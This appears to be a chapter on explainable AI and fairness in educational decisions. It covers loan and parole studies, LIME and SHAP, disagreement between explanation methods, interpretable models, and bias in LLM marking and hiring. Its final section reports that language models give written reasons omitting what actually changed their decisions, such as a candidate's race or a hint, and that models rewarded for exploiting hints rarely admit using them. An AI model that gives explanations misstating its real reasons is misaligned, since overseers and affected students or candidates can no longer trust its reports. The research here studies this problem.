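Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice a proxy and what happens if someone points it out. They asked 350 people to predict which loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. The loan records were real, but the researchers added invented genders and universities. To imitate biased historical data, they made women in the records more likely to repay late.

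Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. Everyone judged ten applicants, received information about the model's bias and then judged ten more. In each round the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. The researchers measured demographic parity as a ratio:

parity = share of women approved / share of men approved

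For the model this was 40% / 60%, or 0.67. US anti-discrimination guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

More than half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how each input had pushed the prediction up or down. When the chart included gender, people noticed the problem, and their rating of the model's fairness fell by 0.89 on a five-point scale. When it included the university, their rating did not change significantly. Both versions of the chart made decisions less equal. The approval rate for women fell by 13 percentage points with the gender chart and by 7 points with the university chart, while the rate for men did not change significantly.

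After the first round, the researchers told all participants that the model had failed the 0.8 test. They also showed some of those who saw universities how strongly each one was associated with women or men. The table shows the resulting changes in the parity ratio, and its university column covers only participants who received both disclosures. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

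| Change in parity ratio | Gender visible | University visible |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | +0.09 | +0.16* |
| Explanations and disclosure, compared with neither | +0.01 | +0.03 |

Disclosing the proxy led people who had explanations to approve 10 percentage points more women and to rate the model as less fair. But this mostly undid the harm that the explanations had caused. People who received both explanations and disclosure made decisions about as equal as those of people who received neither.

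Participants' comments suggest why the charts did harm. People who saw a negative bar beside a women's college sometimes concluded that it was a bad college, so the explanation gave them a reason for the biased prediction. Some still deferred to the model after the disclosure, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others knew about the proxy but could not remember which colleges were for women.

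The benefit of disclosure is less certain than the harm from explanations. Everyone received some disclosure between the rounds, along with survey questions about fairness, so any improvement afterward could have come from the disclosure, from practice, or from being asked about gender. The groups without explanations were also smaller, which made it harder to detect a benefit from disclosure alone.

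Explanations raised accuracy by 4 points when gender was visible and by 2 points when the university was visible. These gains are weak evidence that explanations help people correct bias, because the researchers had tied repayment to gender when they built the data, so people who followed the bias were more often scored as correct. A university that checks its officers' decisions against past grades or admissions could also count biased decisions as correct if those records are biased.

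Highlighting gendered words made decisions more equal in the biography experiment, but a chart that included gender made them less equal in the loan study. One likely reason is that the highlights gave people no reason other than gender to accept the advice, while the loan charts also listed the applicant's job and the size of the loan, which seemed like legitimate reasons to agree. The studies also used different measures of fairness. Explanations in schools and universities would usually resemble the loan charts, because they would list several inputs.

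### Showing the size of the bias

If people struggle to infer bias from a list of inputs, a system could state its bias directly. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this on parole decisions in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans, half Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to people whose criminal records came from the COMPAS data. The researchers altered the profiles so that criminal histories were the same across races and sexes.

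Each participant made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with both advice and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, against which racial group, and how much each input contributed. The researchers simulated both the advice and the charts. They balanced the advice so that it recommended granting and denying parole equally often for every group, whether or not the person had reoffended, and they generated the figures in the charts at random.

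They then calculated how differently each participant treated the groups, regardless of which group did better. By this measure, decisions with the chart were significantly fairer than unaided decisions. They describe the improvement over unexplained advice as marginal in the paper's abstract but significant in its conclusion.

Even the comparison with unaided decisions is doubtful, because participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition. A person who decides about only four Black and four white candidates will often treat the groups differently by chance, since a single decision changes one group's rate by 25 points. With more decisions, such differences shrink. If someone tosses a coin for each of m candidates from each group, the average gap in denial rates is

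expected gap = (2m choose m) / 4ᵐ

where "2m choose m" is the number of ways to pick m items from 2m. The results are close to what this formula predicts:

| | Unaided | Advice | Advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap in denial rates by race | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Gap in denial rates by sex | 22.9 points | 18.8 points | 11.7 points |
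| Gap expected from tossing a coin | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |

Participants were not choosing at random, so some of the gaps may reflect real bias. But we would expect the same steady fall across the table if the charts had no effect. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether the charts have an effect.

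The study also reports that the share of denials that were correct rose from 45% unaided to 63% with the chart. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so people who were right 60% of the time must have been right in more than half of their combined denials. But the 45% is an average of each person's percentage, which can mislead when some people deny parole to only one or two candidates. The improvement may therefore be another effect of the small number of unaided decisions.

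The charts showed random figures, so if they did make people fairer, it cannot have been by helping them correct the AI's real bias. The charts may have made people more careful, but Daish and colleagues say the cause is unclear. Participants also found the system harder to use with the charts, and about 40% of the time they misidentified which group the bias disadvantaged. Telling reviewers about bias directly is still a reasonable idea, but this experiment gives little evidence that it works.

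### Reviewing admissions and grades

Human review can reduce bias in some settings. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who reviewed an AI's recommendations raised a score for gender fairness from at most 0.699 to 0.791. A university should not assume that such a review works because of an explanation, partly because reviewers may not read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not read every explanation in detail, although the researchers had assumed they would.

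An admissions officer might see that an applicant lost six points because of her school's record, and know that pupils from one minority mostly attend schools with low records. The officer could admit everyone from those schools who narrowly missed the threshold. That might narrow the gap between groups, but if a colleague admitted only half of them, two applicants with the same file could get different decisions. It would be better for the university to measure the disparity and, if it cannot justify using the school record, change the formula for everyone. The officer could then concentrate on what the score cannot take into account, such as an illness or a mistyped result.

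Goyal and colleagues also think that institutions should ideally fix a known bias in the model, but note that many have no access to the model. A university that buys an essay-marking tool may have none. Suppose the tool marks down students who write in a second language and gives "limited sentence variety" as the reason. Sentence variety seems relevant to the quality of an essay, so a lecturer may accept this explanation more readily than one that mentioned nationality. She would do better to mark the essay herself before seeing the tool's mark, and to know in advance how the tool's errors differ between groups of students.

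To test whether its reviewers correct bias, the university could have other examiners mark a sample of essays without seeing the tool's marks. It could then count, for each group of students, how many wrong marks the reviewers corrected and how many right marks they changed to wrong ones. Admissions would be harder to test this way because no one knows how rejected applicants would have done.

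## When explanation methods disagree about the same student

A teacher or admissions officer who receives an explanation usually sees only one method's result. In 2022, researchers applied five methods to the same predictions about students in online courses and got noticeably different accounts of which factors had mattered. Often nobody can establish which account is right, which is one of the main reasons to prefer a model that people can read.

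### How LIME and SHAP work

Take an invented model that predicts a student's chance of passing an online course, in per cent, from her average quiz result and the percentage of videos she has watched:

chance of passing = 20 + 0.6 × quizzes + 0.2 × videos

The average student has 60 for both quizzes and videos and a 68% chance of passing. One student has 50 for quizzes and 40 for videos, so her chance is 58%. LIME and SHAP run the model on different inputs and record its outputs, so they don't need the formula.

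Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* It has five steps:

1. Create many artificial students by randomly changing the real student's inputs.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Give each artificial student a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real student and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a short formula to the predictions, so that errors on the most heavily weighted students count most.
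5. Report the weights in that formula as the explanation.

LIME would recover the weights of 0.6 and 0.2 for the invented model, but real black boxes are less regular. If the model also took 15 points off anyone with less than 45 for quizzes, the student's prediction would stay the same. However, a larger σ would give artificial students below 45 more influence, which would raise the weight LIME reports for quizzes. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no short formula that is faithful if the model is very irregular near the student. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing this to the user.

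SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the average prediction, adds the student's real inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. It then averages each input's changes over every possible order. In symbols, the share of input i is

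φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. The sum covers every set S that excludes i, and the fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always ½.

We still have to decide what to use in place of an unknown input. If we use the average, knowing only the quizzes gives 20 + 30 + 12 = 62, and knowing only the videos gives 20 + 36 + 8 = 64. The shares are then

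quizzes: ½(62 − 68) + ½(58 − 64) = −6

videos: ½(64 − 68) + ½(58 − 62) = −4

The SHAP values add up to −10 percentage points, the difference between the student's prediction of 58% and the average of 68%. LIME makes quizzes three times as important as videos, while SHAP makes them one and a half times as important. Both are correct, because LIME measures how steeply the prediction changes with each input, and SHAP also accounts for how far the student is from the average.

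### When the inputs are correlated

Using the average for an unknown input ignores any connection between quizzes and videos. Suppose students who are 10 points below average on one are typically 8 points below average on the other. Someone who knew only the student's 40 for videos would expect 44 for quizzes, not the average of 60, and someone who knew only her 50 for quizzes would expect 52 for videos. SHAP can use these estimates instead of the averages.

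| | Unknown input set to its average | Unknown input estimated from the known one |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, neither input known | 68 | 68 |
| Prediction, only quizzes known | 62 | 60.4 |
| Prediction, only videos known | 64 | 54.4 |
| Prediction, both known | 58 | 58 |
| Share of quizzes | −6 | −2 |
| Share of videos | −4 | −8 |

The main reason for the student's low prediction changes from quizzes to videos, although the model and the student are the same. With estimates, her quiz result partly counts in her favour, because 50 is better than we would expect from her video watching.

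Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the prediction meets three reasonable conditions, but their proof does not determine what should replace an unknown input. They define SHAP using estimates based on the known inputs, and treat averages as an approximation for when inputs are independent. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They tested this on a model of loan defaults by resetting each applicant's inputs to the average, starting with those that had the largest shares. The predicted risk fell much faster when they had calculated the shares without using correlations between inputs. In a second test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug in which 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response. Shares calculated using correlations identified more of those 40 genes.

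A student who wants to know how a model treated her therefore needs the version that ignores correlations, while a researcher looking for possible causes of failure may prefer the other. Estimates that account for correlations can even give a share to an input the model never uses. Chen and colleagues built a model of mortality that left out body mass index, and the index still received a share because it correlates with inputs such as waist size. They suggest this could help reveal proxies, but auditors would still need data on the protected characteristic.

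Ignoring correlations has a different drawback, because it can test the model on students who could not exist, such as one with perfect quiz results who never logged in. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats both approaches as seriously flawed. Chen and colleagues' view is more useful in practice, as long as whoever presents the explanation says which approach they chose.

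### Five methods on the same predictions

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) gave the problem its name and reported that 84% of the practitioners interviewed encountered it in their daily work. Later that year, *Evaluating the Explainers* (Swamy, Krco and colleagues, 2022) studied it in education, where most earlier research had used a single explanation method.

The researchers studied five online courses that EPFL, a Swiss university, ran between 2013 and 2015. Two were versions of a course on digital signal processing, and the others covered geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. For each course, they trained a neural network to predict from students' clicks who would pass. The inputs were 42 measures for each week, such as time spent on videos, so a ten-week course had 420 inputs. No computer could try every combination of 420 inputs, so SHAP software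 works from a sample of the combinations.

The researchers chose 100 students from each course, half of whom had passed, and explained every prediction with LIME, two versions of SHAP, and two methods related to counterfactuals, DiCE and CEM. DiCE looks for small changes that would reverse the prediction, and CEM looks for what must be absent for the prediction to stay the same.

The researchers put all the importance scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them in three ways. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two methods rank the inputs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Jensen-Shannon distance compares the scores themselves. Principal component analysis reduces each long list of scores to two numbers, so each combination of method and course can be plotted as a point.

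On that map, the points clustered by method, not by course. A SHAP explanation for the course on African cities was more like a SHAP explanation for microcontrollers than like a LIME explanation for African cities. By the other two measures, the choice of method also affected the explanations much more than the course did. The two versions of SHAP nearly matched, DiCE was fairly close to them, and LIME was the furthest from the rest. In one signal processing course, LIME placed all the importance on the second half, while CEM also picked out behaviour in the first week. Teachers could therefore have drawn different conclusions about when students needed help.

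Some of this disagreement comes from the methods' designs. LIME normally keeps only ten inputs, so its list differs from any that spreads importance widely, and CEM and DiCE measure something different from SHAP. The methods also agreed to some extent, since their five top-five lists contained 13 different inputs out of a possible 25. But the comparison left out whether each input raised or lowered the prediction, so it could have missed other disagreements.

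### Which explanation educators believed

The follow-up, *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2022), compared LIME and SHAP on nine courses and again found that they picked very different inputs for the same course. Sometimes they also disagreed about whether an input counted for or against a student. For example, LIME counted starting quizzes early in a student's favour, while SHAP counted it against them.

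The researchers then interviewed 26 university educators, using the first five interviews as a pilot. Each of the other 21 saw explanations for two courses and chose the one they trusted most. For each course there were three unlabelled charts, one from LIME, one from SHAP and one that the researchers had deliberately made wrong by presenting signs of passing as signs of failing. Converted from percentages into numbers of people, the choices were:

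| Course | LIME | SHAP | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional programming, partly in class | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Functional programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Geomatics | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 17 | 12 |

Random choice would have given the false explanation about 14 of the 42 votes, so the educators were barely better than chance at avoiding it. Only three of the 21 chose the same method for both courses. Swamy and colleagues think people trusted whichever chart matched their existing beliefs about why students succeed. The group was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, but all of them taught technical subjects, so other teachers would probably not find the task easier.

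Eighteen of the 21 thought of at least one way to improve a course after seeing the results, such as spreading quizzes more evenly. This suggests that explanations can prompt useful discussion, but it does not show that these explanations were accurate, because false ones might have prompted just as many ideas.

At the New Zealand university that Susnjak and colleagues studied, a SHAP chart provided "assurance" that the system for prioritising student support relied on educationally meaningful signals. The EPFL interviews show why a sensible-looking chart is weak evidence that a system relies on such signals.

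### Why there is rarely a right answer

Later research has explained much of the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace it to choices built into each method, such as what replaces a missing input and which artificial cases count as nearby. They also cite a proof that no feature attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that correlated inputs are enough to cause disagreement even if the model simply adds its inputs together, as in the invented example.

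Explanations can also differ between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of such models on 20 datasets and found that 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important inputs. On census data, sex could be among the top three for one model but not the other, so an auditor might question one and clear the other even though their predictions were the same. Both explanations could be faithful, because the models may have reached the same prediction in different ways.

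Explanations usually cannot be checked against a ground truth. Nobody can see how much each input contributed inside a black box, and even seeing inside would not always show which explanation is correct. We know every weight in the invented formula, yet the student's quizzes account for a loss of either 6 points or 2, depending on an assumption. Sarpong and Commey therefore say that asking which explanation is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers.

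Swamy and colleagues checked the explanations against one course's syllabus. Week 5 built on week 4, so they expected students' behaviour in week 4 to matter for the week 5 assignment, and all three methods they tested partly showed this. For week 9, which built on weeks 5 and 6, the methods gave different results, and LIME did not show the connection. But the network may not have used those earlier weeks, in which case LIME correctly left them out.

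Some narrower questions do have definite answers. For example, a counsellor might ask what the model would predict for the student if her quiz average were 60 and nothing else changed. Anyone with access to the model can run it and get 64%.

### Testing an explanation

Removing an input and checking whether the prediction changes is a good way to expose explanations that name inputs the model ignores. It is less useful for ranking the inputs that do matter, because the ranking can depend on the value that replaces the removed input. Replacing the student's quiz result with the average of 60 raises her prediction by 6 points, and doing the same for videos raises it by 4. But if we use 50, the middle of the scale, changing the quizzes has no effect and changing the videos adds 2 points. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes research in which the ranking of six explanation methods also depended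 on the replacement value.

Removing an input can also create a case unlike any in the model's training data, so the output may change because the case is unusual rather than because information is missing. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that such tests on images do not check whether the network processed the altered image the same way as the original.

Running an explanation method several times on the same student shows whether its explanation depends on chance. LIME creates its artificial students at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty this causes. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), LIME scored about 18% for stability and SHAP about 14% on a neural network trained on census data, while DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks, scored 85%. If the main reason given for a student's prediction changes from run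 to run, the school should not give her any of those reasons. However, a reason that stays the same can still be wrong. The false charts in the EPFL interviews, for example, would have been wrong every time.

The most informative test is to plant a known bias. A university could build a model that takes 10 points off every student from one school, then see which methods rank school attended among the most important inputs. A method that misses such an obvious bias is not worth using, but a method that finds it may still miss a real bias that works through combinations of several inputs.

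Researchers can also turn explanations back into predictions and compare these with the black box's own predictions. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) did this for four methods and found that SHAP came closest and LIME was furthest away. This is some reason to prefer SHAP when the two disagree, although matching a model's outputs does not prove that an explanation is faithful. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that people can also make an explanation look fair when the model is not.

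### The asthma rule and the case for readable models

Rudin would avoid these problems by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the black box. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, students cannot know whether their case is in the other 10%. This objection applies more directly to LIME, which fits an approximate formula, than to SHAP, whose shares add up to the prediction. But an exact total does not guarantee that the individual shares are right, since −6 and −4 have the same total as −2 and −8.

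Her practical argument is that mistakes are harder to find in complicated models. If clerks have a 1% chance of entering each of COMPAS's 130 or so factors incorrectly, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. When a result looks wrong, staff who use a black box with a separate explanation model have to investigate two models instead of one.

The best-known example of what a readable model can reveal comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project in the United States to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, but a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

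The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A system that used the rule to decide admissions could have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they did not know what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression, a simpler model in which they could fix the problem by changing one weight.

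School records could mislead a model in the same way. Suppose students with dyslexia receive extra tutoring and therefore pass more often than average. A model trained on those records would associate dyslexia with a low risk of failing, and a school that relied on the model might take the tutoring away.

The researchers saw that the asthma rule was dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. The Dutch points table was just as readable, but its readers lacked the figures they needed to see the problem. A readable model therefore helps most when its mistakes contradict something its readers know.

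Post-hoc explanations can reveal bad patterns too. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. For a developer, an explanation only has to raise a suspicion that can be tested, for instance by removing the headers. It needs to be much more reliable if a school gives it to a student as the reason for a decision.

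### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up values from a separate graph for each input and a few charts for pairs of inputs. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen one who survived. For readmissions, AUC compares patients who returned to hospital within 30 days with those who did not.

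| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Hospital readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (readable) | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Graphs for inputs and pairs (readable) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The newer model matched or beat the black boxes in the table, although the neural networks of the 1990s had done about equally well on the pneumonia data. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) also describes models of this type as comparable to the best boosted trees. The newer model had also learned the asthma pattern, but an expert could remove it by deleting one graph.

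Rudin's explanation is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. To find it, a computer can search for the model that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Such searches can be difficult, and Rudin concedes that many organisations lack the expertise to build interpretable models. Her argument also implies that the reasons a student receives depend partly on which of several equally good models the school picked. But if that model is readable, the reasons at least describe how it made the decision.

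Models designed to be readable can still be hard to follow. The pneumonia model had 56 graphs and charts. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves in such models are often too irregular for people to check against what they know. Koike's simpler version was about as accurate on six datasets as standard models without feature pairs, and came close to models with them.

There is less evidence for student data. Swamy and colleagues chose a type of neural network that improved balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to students who pass and students who fail, by an average of 26.8% over traditional methods. That is a large advantage, but they measured it on one course. The traditional methods also included random forests, which are black boxes, so the comparison does not show how well the best readable model would have done.

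Before training the networks in the same study, the researchers used logistic regression on the first two weeks' grades to remove students who were almost certain to fail. This reduced the number of students from 75,992 to 19,805, so a simple, readable model was enough for about three quarters of them.

*A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) reports high accuracy for a system that sorts students into readable types, such as "chronic repeaters". Advisers said the types matched their own categories. This is encouraging for adoption but weak evidence of accuracy, because the educators at EPFL readily accepted a false explanation that suited them.

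Rudin proposes that governments require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurately interpretable models perform the same task. These reports could give schools better evidence. Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

Essays and images are harder to model interpretably, because a short formula over individual words or pixels would mean little. Rudin argues that designers can still build in some interpretability. She describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as a typical head or wing, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from. A person can see which examples contributed to the result, but not why two patches were scored as similar.

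*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) pursues the same aim for text. It argues that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee a good explanation of an ordinary language model, because training rewards correct predictions without tying them to anything a person can interpret. A university could get part of the benefit with an ordinary model by having it score an essay on each criterion of the marking scheme, then combining the scores with published weights. Students could check how the total was calculated, but not how the model reached each score. Asking the model to explain its scores would not solve this, because a fluent explanation may also misstate how the model reached them.

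## When a language model's stated reasons leave out its bias

A language model that marks an essay can also write a comment justifying the mark. It generates the comment like any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given everything before it. The comment therefore need not describe what produced the mark, even though it reads like an examiner's account of their reasoning.

If the model gives the mark before the comment, the comment cannot have influenced the mark, and the model only has to produce reasons that fit it. If the comment comes first, it can influence the mark, but so can everything else in the prompt, including the student's name. Suppose a model gives an essay 22 out of 40 and comments that the argument is underdeveloped. This may be true, yet the model might have given the same essay 24 under another name. Someone could discover this by running the model on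 the essay under both names, but not by reading the comment.

### The same résumé under two names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this kind of comparison on hiring. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the names and pronouns to suggest the candidate's race (Black or white) or gender (male or female). Commercial and open models then decided whether to invite each candidate to an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

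With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for written reasoning first removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap was 12 points.

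The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In the best-known experiments on human employers, by contrast, résumés with white-sounding names received more replies, so a reviewer who looked only for that familiar bias would have missed this one. The gaps remained when the researchers deleted phrases about diversity from the company's description. Removing names would not have eliminated them either, because the open models also favoured candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black university.

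In conditions where the decisions were measurably biased, none of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender. The researchers checked it with a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, and found no mention of race or gender there either.

In one of these pairs, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker". Both explanations listed about 20 years of experience, leadership and an engineering degree as strengths, and a government background and a poorly presented résumé as weaknesses. The explanation for Williams described the government experience as transferable, while the one for Baker gave it as a reason he might not be in the top tier. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who saw only one. A single changed decision does not prove bias, since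 any small change to a prompt can change the outcome of a close case, but these changes favoured one group more often.

### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then reduced the bias by changing the models' internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers, so that moving along it makes the model treat the text as more or less about, for example, a woman. The method has four steps, which the researchers applied at every layer:

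1. Run the model on invented scenarios about white and Black people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction that separates the groups, adjusting for how much each number normally varies.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation to that midpoint and leave everything else about it unchanged.

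They did the same for gender. If v is an activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and b is the midpoint, the new activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, which vary equally, and the group averages are (9, 8) and (1, 2). The direction is then (0.8, 0.6). The groups lie at 12 and 2 along it, so the midpoint is 7. A résumé under one name produces (9, 3), which lies at 9, and the same résumé under another name produces (5.8, 0.6), which lies at 5. The edit moves both to (7.4, 1.8), and the rest of the model can no longer tell them apart.

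In the four open models, this reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the candidate's university was the only clue to race, although the researchers had found the directions using different texts. To see what else had changed, they gave the models MMLU, a general knowledge test, and compared how many candidates they accepted with the realistic prompts before and after the intervention.

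| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Candidates accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was small except in the smallest model. The changes in acceptance rates are more worrying. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to the removal of bias, but that cannot easily explain Gemma-3 12B's rise of 13.5 points. If two groups of equal size are 12 points apart, raising the lower one to match the higher adds only 6 points to the average. Even if race and gender each made a 12-point difference, raising everyone to the most favoured group's rate would add only 12 points. The edit probably also made the model less strict with everyone, which would matter a great deal in marking.

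This is still the strongest evidence among these cases that interpretability can reduce bias. In the loan and biography experiments, people had to use the explanations to correct the model's decisions themselves, and they did so poorly. In this case, researchers used what they had learned about how the model worked to change the model.

However, the method requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could not use it on the commercial models, and neither could a university that rents a model from a supplier. Someone must also decide in advance which characteristics to neutralise. The study compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and it did not test whether the edited models chose better candidates. The researchers tried to predict from a model's internals whether it would become biased in realistic settings, but the results were inconclusive.

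### How often models mention a hint they have used

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering. To test whether this reasoning is complete, researchers add a hint to a question and look at cases where the hint changes the answer. Because they know the hint influenced the model in those cases, they can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Anthropic tested two models this way in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned using them in fewer than 2% of cases.

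Young repeated the test on 12 open models, including several released in early 2026. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. Of the 10,276 answers that changed to match a hint, 70% came with written reasoning that acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size.

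These higher figures do not show that models have become more open about their reasons. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, had an acknowledgement rate of 75% in Young's study. To explain the higher rate, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the definition of acknowledgement was broader. Classifying the same answers a second way raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%.

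A student would usually see only the final answer, which leaves out much more than the working does. Young's rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. An exam board that kept the working might find influences that the comment omits. But it should not expect to find bias this way, since Claude 4 Sonnet's working never mentioned race or gender, even when these changed its decision. Unlike a hint, which is a statement the model can refer to, a name may shift many small judgements without appearing in any of them.

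### Identical work, different marks

Experiments on marking have found similar problems, though the results vary widely between models. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 short essays and reworded each in three ways while trying to keep its content the same. They told two open models to mark only the content, out of 10, and to ignore grammar and style. These are the average deductions:

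| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same changes made little difference in mathematics and programming. All six deductions in the table were statistically significant, so the instruction failed. It is harder to say how much of each deduction was unfair, because rewriting an essay in slang can also make its argument less precise. Both models are now old.

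An essay can reveal things about a student even when their name is hidden. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o gave a guess based on an essay alone, it identified the writer's gender correctly 86% to 96% of the time and whether they were a native speaker 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had identified them correctly. This does not prove that the identification caused the errors, since the essays most easily recognized as the work of non-native speakers may also have been the hardest to mark.

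Marking in mathematics can also be biased. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes two sets of answers with identical calculations. One mentioned an expensive supermarket and violin recitals, and the other a discount shop and a pickup truck. Eight models marked each set 30 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the poorer-sounding student about 10 percentage points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo about 2 points lower. Five others showed no difference, but only because they gave both students full marks even though two of the six answers in each set were wrong. Because there was only one pair of students, the gaps could reflect particular words rather than social class.

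Bias can affect a model's comments on an essay even if its marks are fair. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds and changed only the description of the student. When the prompt described the student by race, as an English learner or as having a learning disability, the comments often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. A student may be pleased with such comments but gets less help from them with the next essay.

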